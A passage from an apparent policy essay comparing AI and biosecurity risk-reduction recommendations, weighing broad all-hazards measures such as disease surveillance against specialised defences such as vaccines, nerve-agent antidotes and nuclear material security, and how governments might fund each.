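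Neither list gives costs or an order of priority. Bajema and Zarka number their recommendations without saying that the first matters most, and FAS warns governments not to treat its pillars as a sequence. The six areas where FAS thinks risk reduction is most tractable make up its whole programme: government capacity, testing, technical controls, rules for use, defence and resilience. It calls testing an immediate task and insists that nothing else will work without government capacity. Beyond that, it offers little help to a department that can afford only two of the six.

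FAS does not choose between its pillars because every layer has gaps and the value of each pillar depends on how AI develops. It would put more emphasis on careful purchasing and gathering evidence if AI is overhyped, and on security and early warning if AI is becoming autonomous. But a finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend on each layer. The two lists agree on public health, model testing, human control in nuclear systems and the use of AI for defence. This agreement is some evidence for those priorities, because the groups started from different concerns, but they might not agree if each had to say what it would cut to pay for its list.

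### Broad measures and specialised defences

All-hazards measures remain useful when a forecast is wrong, which is the strongest argument for them. A hospital laboratory that can identify an unfamiliar disease helps whether the disease came from a bat, an accident or an attacker using AI. Bajema and Zarka recommend public health for this reason, and FAS writes that such measures matter even if the most extreme risks from AI and biology never appear.

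A specialised defence usually does more than a general one against the threat it was built for, so the choice between them depends partly on how many threats are plausible. Suppose better surveillance cuts deaths by 10% for any biological agent, while a vaccine cuts them by 60% for one agent and does nothing for the rest. The vaccine reduces expected deaths by 20% if there are three equally likely agents, but by only 5% if there are twelve. It is the better purchase when there are fewer than six agents, and surveillance is better when there are more. The case for surveillance is stronger if attackers switch to agents that the vaccine does not cover.

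There are many possible biological weapons agents, which favours broad countermeasures. For the worst cases, Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend adaptable vaccine methods, which Danzig also favours, and diagnostic tests that can detect a disease nobody was looking for.

Specialised defences suit chemical weapons better than general ones. Few chemicals make suitable weapons, and several of the main ones are nerve agents whose effects can be treated with some of the same drugs. Nerve agents can also kill within minutes, so a surveillance system that detects unusual illness over several days cannot replace masks, detectors and antidotes that are already in place. Securing nuclear material is also a specialised defence, and it works because every nuclear weapon requires scarce fissile material.

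Specific measures can also be very good value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that eradicating smallpox cost less than $300 million, or about $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars, and likely saved millions of lives. That is less than $1,500 per life. But the campaign succeeded against one well-understood disease that was already killing people, which is a much easier target than an unknown weapon.

If governments rely on broad measures, specialised defences may slowly lose funding. A health minister can cite natural outbreaks to show that surveillance was useful, while a team that trains to treat nerve agent casualties may go twenty years without a case. If both count as "preparedness" in one budget, the team is easier to cut, and the reported total may not show the loss.

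Paying for broad measures mainly from the health budget, as in the earlier example of disease laboratories, would reduce this danger. So would guaranteeing minimum funding for specialised defences. That minimum should cover whatever takes longest to rebuild, such as experienced staff, laboratories that can handle nerve agents, and production lines for antidotes that few others buy. Masks and ordinary medical supplies need less guaranteed funding, because the government can buy more when the threat changes, provided it orders before everyone else does.
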